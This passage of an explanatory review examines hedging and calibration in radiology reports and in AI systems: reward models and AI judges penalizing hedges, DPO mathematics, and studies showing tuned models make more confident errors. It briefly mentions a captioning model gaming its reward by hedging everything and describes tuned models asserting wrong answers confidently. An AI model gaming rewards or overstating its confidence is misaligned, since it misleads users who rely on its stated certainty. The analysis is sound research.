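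Individual radiologists also differed. One, whom the paper calls Bo, often wrote "may", while another, Christen, often wrote "likely". A third, Avinash, had a calibration curve similar to Bo's but a larger overall error, presumably because Avinash used the worst-calibrated phrases more often.

The choice of patients could also have affected the results. The hospital's records for those months covered about 70,000 patients, and most did not have both scans within 12 hours. If doctors ordered a CT after "possible pneumonia" mainly when the patient also had a fever or was getting worse, pneumonia would be more common in these pairs than among all patients with a "possible" report, making "possible" look more underconfident than it is.

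### Which words to change

To improve calibration, Wang and colleagues calculate how often a radiologist should replace one phrase with another. For each pair of phrases, they work out what would happen to the error if the second phrase replaced every use of the first. The cost of replacing phrase k with phrase l is

C(k→l) = [ECE(after replacing k with l) − ECE(now)] / a_k

where a_k is the share of reports that use phrase k. A negative cost means that the replacement helps. In the edema example, replacing every "likely" with "maybe" lowers the error from 0.21 to 0.1875. Dividing the change by 0.6 gives a cost of −0.0375. Replacing every "maybe" with "likely" raises the error to 0.26 and has a cost of +0.125.

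The researchers then use optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move quantities from one arrangement to another, to produce a table T. Each entry T(k, l) is the share of all reports that should change from phrase k to phrase l. The researchers choose T mainly to minimize the sum of C(k→l) × T(k, l). In the example, that alone would turn every "likely" into "maybe", so they add a penalty for changing how often each phrase occurs overall. The result might be that 30% of the "likely" reports should say "maybe".

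The table does not show which reports to change. If a radiologist randomly picked 18 of the 60 "likely" reports to change, the disease rate in the other 42 would still be about 60%, and the error would fall only from 0.210 to 0.203. A radiologist who could pick out the weakest cases would do better, but that requires a better reading of the images. If only 6 of the 18 patients picked this way had edema, the disease rate among the remaining "likely" patients would rise to 71%.

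The method recommended replacing both "present" and "likely" with "may" for the real edema reports, and "absent" with "may" for atelectasis. (A figure caption in the paper gives "present" instead of "absent" for atelectasis, but this must be a slip, since that change would make the reports even less confident.) The researchers worked out the replacements on half of the data and tested them on the other half, where calibration improved.

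A radiologist who followed the recommendation for atelectasis would hedge about a finding they had reported as absent. Hedging may be right if the clinician wants to know whether any lung tissue has collapsed. But a small collapse that is obvious on CT can be invisible on an X-ray, so "absent" may have been a fair description of the image.

Better calibration can also make reports less useful. Wang and colleagues warn against changing every "present" to "maybe", because the reports would lose much of their information. Their results for language models illustrate the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, answered 33% of a set of questions about common misconceptions correctly. Changing its certainty phrases cut its calibration error from 0.25 to 0.04 and its Brier score (the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes) from 0.30 to 0.21. However, attaching "33%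 likely" to every answer would have scored about 0.22, so the corrected phrases were well calibrated but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Appendicitis reports

The evidence that radiologists' wording distinguishes patients who have the disease from those who don't is much clearer for appendicitis. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* covers 983 CT reports by 39 radiologists at a large hospital in Bangkok. Of the patients, 393 (40%) turned out to have appendicitis.

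An emergency radiologist who didn't know the outcomes sorted the reports by the wording of the impression. The radiologist classed reports with phrases such as "normal appendix" as negative, those with "cannot be excluded", "possible" or "probable" as indeterminate, and those with "likely", "consistent with" or a plain statement of appendicitis as positive. Two other radiologists then reread the full text of the indeterminate reports, without looking at the scans, and judged whether the writer had meant something firmer.

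| Category | Original reports | Share with appendicitis | Reports after rereading | Share with appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 479 | 0.8% | 512 | 1.0% |
| Indeterminate | 152 | 35.5% | 119 | 44.5% |
| Positive | 352 | 95.2% | 352 | 95.2% |

The original categories separate the patients very well. A model that changed "appendicitis cannot be excluded" to "appendicitis" would move a patient from a group where about a third had the disease to one where nearly everyone did.

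The table is less informative about individual phrases. The indeterminate group includes both "less likely" and "probable", which could have had very different disease rates. The positive group includes plain statements as well as "likely", so its 95.2% rate doesn't show that "likely" was right 95% of the time. The result is so far compatible with the overconfident use of "likely" in Boston.

The separation may also look somewhat better than it was. The study left out reports in which the radiologist couldn't see the appendix, which would have been among the most doubtful. Patients who didn't have surgery got their final diagnosis from the doctors treating them, who may have relied partly on the CT report.

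The two readers reclassified 33 reports on rereading, all as negative, and only one of those patients had appendicitis. In one case, a radiologist had written "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded" about a borderline-sized appendix, but the readers took the whole report to mean that the appendix was normal. Hedges like this added little because the rest of the report gave a firmer conclusion. The other 119 reports stayed indeterminate, and almost half of those patients had appendicitis. Removing every hedge to make the reports sound firmer would mostly have hidden real doubt.

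The investigators suggest that imprecise wording may have led to unnecessary operations, because 61.3% of patients with indeterminate reports had surgery for presumed appendicitis, compared with 3.1% of those with negative reports. These figures use the categories after rereading, so the 61.3% covers patients whose reports were still indeterminate. The 33 patients whose reports changed are in the negative group, where 16 of 512 had surgery. At most 16 of the 33 therefore had an operation, and the number may be much lower.

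Even the unpopular advice to correlate with the clinical picture indicated doubt in these reports. It appeared in 32.8% of the reports that remained indeterminate, 6.3% of the negative ones and 0.9% of the positive ones. If a model added the advice to every report, readers could no longer take it as a sign of doubt.

The investigators also tried replacing the radiologists' wording with a checklist that assigned each patient a level of certainty based on the width of the appendix and three signs of inflammation. With a cutoff of 7 millimeters for the width, 27.9% of patients fell into the "possible" and "probable" levels. The checklist's best yes-or-no split was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the radiologists' wording. The difference is small, but it suggests that the wording includes some judgment beyond those four findings. If the hedge were removed, a reader might not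 be able to reconstruct it from the rest of the report.

Some sets of certainty phrases match disease frequency less closely. *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms* examined reports on lymph node cells from dogs and cats. Diagnoses marked "possible" were correct in 86.7% of cases and those marked "probable" in 76.7%, the reverse of the order the words imply. Only "cannot rule out", at 28.6%, differed significantly from the other phrases. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 15 "possible" diagnoses and 7 "cannot rule out" diagnoses. Still, a rewrite that confused "possible" with "probable" in these reports would probably have lost less information than one that dropped "cannot rule out".

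### Preserving the wording or correcting it

Radiologists' phrases are informative enough to be worth keeping, but they aren't perfectly calibrated, so preserving a report's wording can conflict with making it accurate. For example, a faithful summary keeps a radiologist's "likely edema", even though the Boston data suggest that "may" would often be better calibrated.

A model that rewrites a single report usually can't make the correction well, because it has only the text and doesn't know how often this radiologist's "likely" is right for this condition. A clinician who has learned from experience to discount that radiologist's "likely" would also discount the corrected phrase. It makes more sense to give radiologists feedback on their phrasing before they write. It is still unclear whether they can use it, and MIT News reports that Wang and colleagues want to study how receptive radiologists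 are and whether they can adjust their habits.

A model can also improve calibration by accident. If "possibly" understates the risk, strengthening it to "probably" might bring the wording closer to the true rate of disease, even though the model has no new evidence about the patient. The same change would make the edema reports worse, because the radiologists were already overconfident in them. A researcher who measured only average calibration could therefore miss that a model regularly changes what radiologists wrote.

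## How raters and reward models can penalize hedges

A model can learn to drop hedges even from raters who never considered them. Raters choose between two whole answers, and tuning makes the model produce more of whatever the chosen answers have in common. Even a slight preference against hedges could have a large effect, but it is harder to establish whether raters have one, and why.

### From choices to rewards

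Most preference tuning relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

How often raters pick each answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, raters pick each answer half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they pick A about 73% of the time. Developers train the reward model to give rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

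They then tune the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from a reference model, usually the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution to this problem:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the request, y is a possible answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability of giving that answer, and π is the tuned model's. β is the penalty weight, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same solution. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the ratio of π to π_ref replaces the reward. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model.

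Suppose raters compare two answers that differ only in a hedge and pick the hedged one 45% of the time. The reference model hedges such answers 60% of the time, and β is 0.1.

- The raters' odds of picking the hedged answer are 45 to 55, or 0.818, so its reward is lower by 0.20 (the natural logarithm of 0.818 is −0.20).
- Dividing by β gives −2.0, and e^−2.0 is about 0.134.
- The reference model's odds of hedging are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.134 gives 0.20.
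- Odds of 0.20 correspond to a probability of about 17%.

Hedging therefore falls from 60% to 17%, although the raters were almost evenly split. The table shows how the result depends on the raters and β.

| Raters pick the hedged answer | Hedging after tuning, β = 0.1 | Hedging after tuning, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 92% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 49% | 50% | 58% |
| 45% | 17% | 50% |
| 40% | 3% | 40% |

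Like the earlier example, this one assumes ideal optimization, and the effect is usually weaker in practice. A reward model may never separate a weak preference about hedges from whatever else influenced the raters. Raters who dislike a hedge in a trivia answer may also not mind it in medical advice, so the language model could learn to drop hedges only in trivia. But a reward model can also exaggerate what it learned from the raters, making the penalty larger than their choices justify.

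### What raters chose

Much of the later research builds on Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, who studied models from 2023 and earlier. They searched four preference datasets for hedges and boosters. The datasets include answers to web research questions, summaries and conversations with an assistant. (One of the four is synthetic, so people may not have made all of the choices.)

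Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Boosters, which express emphatic confidence, were also more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with boosters. They conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favor of certainty.

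This gap is small. If hedges occur in 4.47% of chosen and 5.02% of rejected texts, then raters chose about 47% of the texts that contained one. With 47% in the worked example, hedging would still fall from 60% to about 32%, but only if the hedges themselves made raters less likely to choose a text.

Raters may not have penalized the hedges themselves, because the hedged answers could have been worse in other ways. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions and told them to express their certainty, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with boosters 53% of the time. Given pairs with those success rates, a rater who recognizes correct answers, has no opinion about hedges, and chooses at random when both answers are right or both are wrong would pick the hedged answer only about 40% of the time. Accuracy alone could therefore produce a gap at least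 as large as the one in the preference datasets, but those datasets contain different kinds of questions, so the calculation doesn't show that accuracy caused their gap.

In a newer analysis, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to find the main ways paired answers differ in seven datasets. A language model then described each difference in words, and a regression estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length as a possible confounder.

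In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Zhou and colleagues also used, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14% less often. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers won 8% more often. But in PRISM, where people discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion with many models, answers that asserted definitive opinions won 8% less often. Raters there seem to have wanted balance, although they also disliked answers that took no position.

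The HH-RLHF result matters most for hedges, but it combines expressing uncertainty ("It's probably a virus") with deflecting the question ("I'm not able to say"). A rater could reasonably reject the deflection without objecting to the hedge. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on such choices may not learn the difference and may avoid expressing uncertainty altogether. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, and their estimates are correlations, so the result can't show that raters would reject a hedge justified by the evidence.

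### What reward models score

Researchers can test whether a reward model penalizes hedging itself, rather than worse answers, by adding a hedge and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. Zhou and colleagues tried this with OpenAssistant's open reward model, which was trained on the same four datasets. They asked for the capitals of countries and scored responses that used 30 common phrases. Plain statements averaged 4.03, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

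Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged answers means that raters would pick the plain one more than 99% of the time, but the actual raters were nowhere near that one-sided. However, Zhou and colleagues describe the responses as phrases such as "I think it's", so the reward model may have been scoring fragments with little content. Also, a hedge about a capital city, which one can look up, tells the reader only that the speaker doesn't know, whereas "possible pneumonia" often describes the limits of the image.

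In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." They argue that a sensible reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer lowest.

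All five models departed from this order. The table shows how much less often each model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer included a hedge, averaged over four question sets. The other columns give results for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Reward model | Drop in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Prefers hedged correct to plain wrong (MMLU) | Prefers hedged wrong to plain wrong (MMLU) |
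|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 points | 46.0% | 37.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 56.8% | 28.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 55.6% | 6.1% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 46.3% | 2.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | 30.9% | 2.9% |

The Skywork Llama model led a major ranking of reward models when Fein and colleagues tested it, and on MMLU it preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged correct one more than half the time. The newer models also penalized hedges more than the old one did, but this is limited evidence of a trend because three of the four models come from one developer and share a training method.

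The penalty hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. The Skywork Llama model preferred the plain version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions it got right and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong. The one clear exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was the AllenAI model on questions with especially plausible wrong answers, where it preferred a hedged wrong answer to a plain one 63% of the time.

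Fein and colleagues then averaged each model's internal activity for hedged answers and for plain ones, took the difference as a "hedging direction", and removed it before the model computed its score. The average penalty shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, while the models' mean accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. Penalizing hedges was evidently not necessary for identifying good answers, so the penalty is hard to defend as a by-product of good judgment.

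These results establish that reward models can penalize a hedge for its own sake, but not how widely they do so. Fein and colleagues tested a single opening phrase about the speaker's own doubt, on questions with known answers, and did not train any language model on the biased scores. A reward model could penalize "I'm not entirely sure" without penalizing "cannot exclude" in the middle of a report. Fein and colleagues also cite Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favor high stated confidence, but a confidence statement is also different from a professional hedge. The largest AI companies generally keep their reward models private, so outsiders can't run the same test on them.

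### AI judges and written rules

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges by adding common hedges and boosters to answers without changing the content. The judges received a reference answer and only had to mark each answer correct or incorrect.

As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of a set of correct answers when they were stated plainly and 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama 3 8B, the smallest judge, the acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo was an exception, accepting slightly more of the hedged answers (88.5% against 86.5%). The size of the effect also depended on the task. When GPT-4o had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, it chose the correct one only 5 points less often when that response was hedged.

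The bias can reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, it won only 22.8% of the time.

Nine people also did the marking task, and hedges barely affected their accuracy, which was 87.0% on hedged answers and 87.3% on plain ones. Like the AI judges, they had the reference answer, so they could check the content and ignore the tone. Raters usually have no reference answer, so confident wording may be one of their few clues. The experiment involved only 100 answers, and participants judged correctness, not preference, but it suggests that raters' response to hedges depends as much on the information they have as on their taste.

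Some developers write rules about hedges into the scoring. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives AI annotators an honesty rubric for judging whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness. The rubric lists words such as "probably" as signs of uncertainty and treats their absence as confidence. An answer with small errors can still score well if it specifies where it might be wrong. Such a rubric would favor hedges if the annotator can tell which answers are correct.

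*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, applies the opposite rule and penalizes excess hedges. Its reward compares the claims in two captions, and a model could game the comparison by hedging everything. To prevent this, the method allows each caption a number of hedges based on its length and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge above that number. Five excess hedges reduce the reward to about 61% of its original value.

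The list of penalized hedges includes "possibly", "probably", "may be", "could be" and "appears", all common in radiology reports. The rule makes sense as a way to discourage vague default answers, but it counts hedges whether or not the image justifies them. A model trained this way on blurred chest X-rays would receive a lower reward for describing them honestly.

### From reward to behavior

A biased reward matters only if the tuned model learns from it. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the model with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF model used more boosters than hedges. The same reversal appeared between the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2.

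The GPT-3 comparison is the more useful of the two, because the LLaMA 2 chat models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and either could have caused the change. But it covers only one family of old models, and the prompts explicitly asked for expressions of certainty, a request that a base model may follow poorly. Newer before-and-after comparisons use models closer to those that now rewrite reports.

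DeVilling (2025) goes much further in *The Polite Liar*, claiming that RLHF rewards the impression of reliability and gives truth no weight. The argument is philosophical and adds no measurements. It also overlooks that raters often recognize and reject false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that both RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A fairer claim is that raters may reward confidence when they can't tell whether an answer is true.

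### What users lose

If hedges were useless to readers, raters would be right to reject them. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which an AI called Marvin answered questions about obscure capital cities. Players could rely on the answer or decide to look it up later. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for deciding to look it up.

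In a preliminary round without scores, 25 people saw only the beginning of each answer. They relied on plain answers 86% of the time and on answers with boosters 89% of the time, but on hedged answers less than 10% of the time. Deleting a hedge therefore increases these readers' reliance almost as much as replacing it with a booster such as "I'm certain".

Reliance on individual hedges varied widely around the average. People relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, but on "I believe it's" 64% and on "It is likely it's" 68%. Zhou and colleagues put middling phrases like the last two in a separate category and found that readers disagreed about them. The radiologist's "likely" would belong in that category, so the low reward scores for hedges may be weak evidence of how reward models treat it.

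Three more groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with feedback:

- For one group, Marvin used boosters only for correct answers and hedges only for wrong ones. These players made the right decision 97% of the time.
- For another, Marvin gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds. Players scored 76% in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, although Marvin's wording was by then accurate.
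- For the last group, Marvin hedged five correct answers instead. Players scored 66% in the early rounds but recovered to 98%.

Overconfidence did more lasting damage than excessive caution. But the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the weakest fifth of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably raised the scores.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found a similar benefit from well-placed hedges. When researchers who knew which of the AI's turns were wrong hedged exactly those turns, people's acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the system chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges were on wrong turns, and the benefit was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Acceptance of the correct turns it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%.

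A rater who sees only one hedged answer can't judge how useful the hedge is. That depends on whether the model hedges its wrong answers more than its right ones, and checking this takes many answers already known to be right or wrong.

### Clinicians as raters

None of the datasets that Zhou or Movva and their colleagues analyzed consists of clinicians' comparisons of radiology reports. Surveys of doctors offer mixed evidence on whether clinicians would favor the hedges. In São Paulo, a much larger share of referring physicians than of radiologists was satisfied with a brief, firm statement about a tumor. Using referring physicians as raters might therefore push a model toward firm wording more than using radiologists would.

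There seems to be no published experiment in which clinicians and lay raters choose between hedged and unhedged versions of the same report. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Some of the raters should also see the CT result or the final diagnosis, to test whether raters dislike hedges or just can't check whether they are warranted.

Even if clinicians value hedges, a few of them in a large pool of raters would make little difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard preference model assumes all raters share the same preferences, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. Suppose that 10 clinicians pick the hedged version 80% of the time and 90 other raters pick it 41% of the time. If all of them rate equally often, the pool picks it 45% of the time, and the reward model learns the same mild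 dislike of hedges as in the worked example. Because it treats all raters alike, it can't learn that the clinicians, who understood the report, preferred the hedged version. One response the review describes is to fit reward models to individual raters or groups.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Models can also become overconfident even when no rater dislikes hedges. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

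Their explanation begins with the base model. Some facts, such as the birthdays of ordinary people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests give developers a reason not to.

On such tests a wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know", so guessing tends to raise the score. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of them right and scores 76, while making 24 false statements. If each wrong answer lost a point, as it did for the people playing with Marvin, the model that guessed would score 52 and the other would still score 70.

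*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of such mainstream tests, because a separate test for false statements would have little influence by comparison. They published a version of this argument in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when unsure.

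This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much they contribute to any model's overconfidence. It also concerns abstaining more than hedging. Right-or-wrong grading does little to directly discourage a word like "probably", but it discourages "atelectasis or pneumonia" much more, because a test with one correct answer usually gives no credit for naming two. This particularly matters for radiology, where "or" was the most frequent hedge in the chest X-ray reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied.

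The two pressures might therefore change a rewritten report in different ways. Raters who prefer plain prose would encourage a model to keep the radiologist's diagnosis but drop the "probably". Right-or-wrong grading would encourage it to pick one diagnosis where the radiologist had offered two. A researcher who counted only dropped hedges would miss this difference, and might blame the raters for a change caused by right-or-wrong grading.

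## What changes between a base model and its tuned version

The most direct way to see what tuning changes is to give a base model and its tuned version the same task. Researchers have done this many times, but they have mostly measured the models' confidence on factual questions and rarely counted hedges.

Suppose a model answers "Probably Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. A researcher can look up the probability that the model gave to the word "Canberra", ask the model how confident it is, or count "probably" as a hedge. These measures can disagree. A model can give "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 and still write "probably". It can also give a hedge a probability close to 1, such as the word "possible" in a radiology report.

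### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after tuning. The base model's token probabilities matched its accuracy well, and the tuned model's matched much less well. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that tuning keeps damaging calibration because developers optimize accuracy and generally don't measure calibration.

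Also in 2023, Tian and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. This was encouraging for hedges, since a hedge is also a way of stating confidence.

Results for newer models are less encouraging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU questions. It tests the tuned versions both with a plain text prompt and in the usual chat format. The table shows the expected calibration error, averaged over the six models.

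| What the researchers measured | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In the chat format, all six tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions on all three measures, even though average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. Tuning caused most of the loss of calibration in the token probabilities, and the chat format caused only a little.

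The errors in stated confidence are so large partly because of how the test works. The models rated each of the four options separately, and only one option was correct, so their ratings should have averaged 0.25. A model that rated its confidence in every option as "high" (0.83) would have an error of 0.58. This design may also help explain the conflict with Tian and colleagues' findings, because a model may be better at rating the answer it would have chosen than the three it would have rejected.

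Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models give higher confidence ratings to an answer when the conversation shows it as their own than when it shows the same answer as the user's. On the verbal scale, the gap averaged 27 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, it was 22 points. If this also happens with medical text, a model checking a report it drafted may rate the findings as more certain than it would rate the same findings in a radiologist's draft.

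### Confident errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the wrong answers that models give with high confidence, which readers are least likely to question. They asked five base models and their tuned versions 22,267 short factual questions. More than half came from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and the rest came from the trivia collection TriviaQA.

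This study also measures token probabilities. A model builds an answer from several tokens (words or pieces of words), so Huang and colleagues combined their probabilities into a geometric mean:

p̄ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

The researchers counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the mean probability of its tokens was at least 0.95. For example, a wrong answer with three tokens of probability 0.99, 0.95 and 0.92 would count, because its mean is about 0.953.

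| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Share of confident answers that were wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

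The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. This is partly because they are confident more often, including when they are right. The last two columns allow for this. In a well-calibrated model, no more than about 5% of the answers above the 0.95 threshold should be wrong. All five base models meet that standard, and none of the tuned ones do.

The direction of the change in confident errors is more reliable than its exact size. For Qwen3 8B, they increase 35-fold in the main results but tenfold in another table in the same paper. Accuracy also falls by 8 to 11 points after tuning in the main results but rises in a breakdown by question set. Still, confident errors rose at least sevenfold in every chat-format comparison between a base model and its official chat version.

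Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models a prompt with just the question, to find out how much of the increase came from the chat format.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the models themselves account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts suggest a larger role for the format. Removing the format eliminated about half of the added errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. Without it, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The control is imperfect, because the prompt for the base models included two sample questions with answers and the bare prompt did not.

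Asking a tuned model the same question again usually doesn't expose a confident error. Across ten new attempts with some randomness, 68% of these errors came back as the same wrong answer. In base models, disagreement between repeated answers was a useful warning: a randomly chosen wrong answer showed more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one 78% of the time. In tuned models this fell to 51%, barely above chance.

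That is a problem for any test of faithful uncertainty that estimates a model's confidence by repeating the question, as Yona and colleagues do. A tuned model that gives the same wrong answer ten times counts as confident, so its unhedged answer would count as faithful even though it misleads the reader. Rewording the question may reveal more doubt. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that a question's phrasing affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of the base model.

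### Which stage of training is responsible

Companies usually release only the finished model and, at most, the base model. The Tülu 3 project also published its intermediate versions, which let Huang and colleagues test Llama 3.1 8B after each stage of training.

| Stage completed | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
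| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| Training on checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

DPO added the most errors, 363 of the total increase of 789. Supervised fine-tuning added 195 and training on checkable answers added 231, so more than half of the increase came from stages that didn't involve comparing two answers. Supervised fine-tuning had the largest relative effect because it quadrupled an error count that had been small.

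These results make it hard to blame preference tuning alone for overconfidence, but they don't fully separate the stages. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so the effect of applying DPO directly to the base model is unknown. Preference tuning can also affect a model indirectly if the answers used for supervised fine-tuning come from another model that was already preference-tuned. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research that identifies synthetic data as one of the main causes of poor calibration.

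A second series, based on Mistral 7B, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop is misleading because the fine-tuned model had started answering in full sentences. Many words in a sentence could easily have been different, which lowers the average probability even if the model assigns a high probability to the fact itself. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

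To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first token, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer options. It fell at every stage in both series. But the first word of a full sentence may be "The", so the lower entropy may reflect a more standard opening rather than greater certainty about the fact.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different test, where models had to choose at random according to given probabilities. A model that should pick one option 70% of the time and another 30%, but always picks the first, is off by 0.30. In the open OLMo 2 series, the base model was off by an average of 0.24, which rose to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after training on checkable answers.

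The same paper compared the base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B, whose developer describes the tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. The distance grew by 0.26, compared with 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was tuned with RLHF. A model's choices can evidently become much less varied without preference tuning.

### A limit on how far DPO can push

Huang and colleagues trace part of the overconfidence to the mathematics of DPO. For each pair of answers, DPO minimizes

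loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Δ measures how much the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, relative to the starting model, beyond any change for the rejected answer. β is the penalty weight. The loss gets smaller as Δ grows but never reaches its minimum, so training always has a reason to widen the gap.

The earlier worked examples had a stopping point because they assumed raters split 55 to 45 on the same comparison. Real datasets often record a single choice for each pair, which looks like a unanimous vote. DPO can then keep making the chosen answer more probable, even if the question concerns an obscure fact the model never learned.

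The proposed remedy, called BDM-DPO, replaces βΔ in the loss with a capped version:

min(βΔ, M), where M = 3.8 × e^(−H / ln V)

H is the entropy of the starting model's first token, and V is its vocabulary size. Once βΔ reaches the cap M, widening the gap no longer lowers the loss, and that pair stops influencing training. The cap is lower when the starting model's first-token prediction was less certain. For Mistral 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the cap is 3.8 if H is 0 and about 2.85 if H is 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these caps correspond to a 98% and a 95% chance that raters would prefer the chosen answer.

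The researchers tested the method by training the tuned version of Mistral 7B further on 3,000 preference pairs. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, bounded DPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 21.3% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
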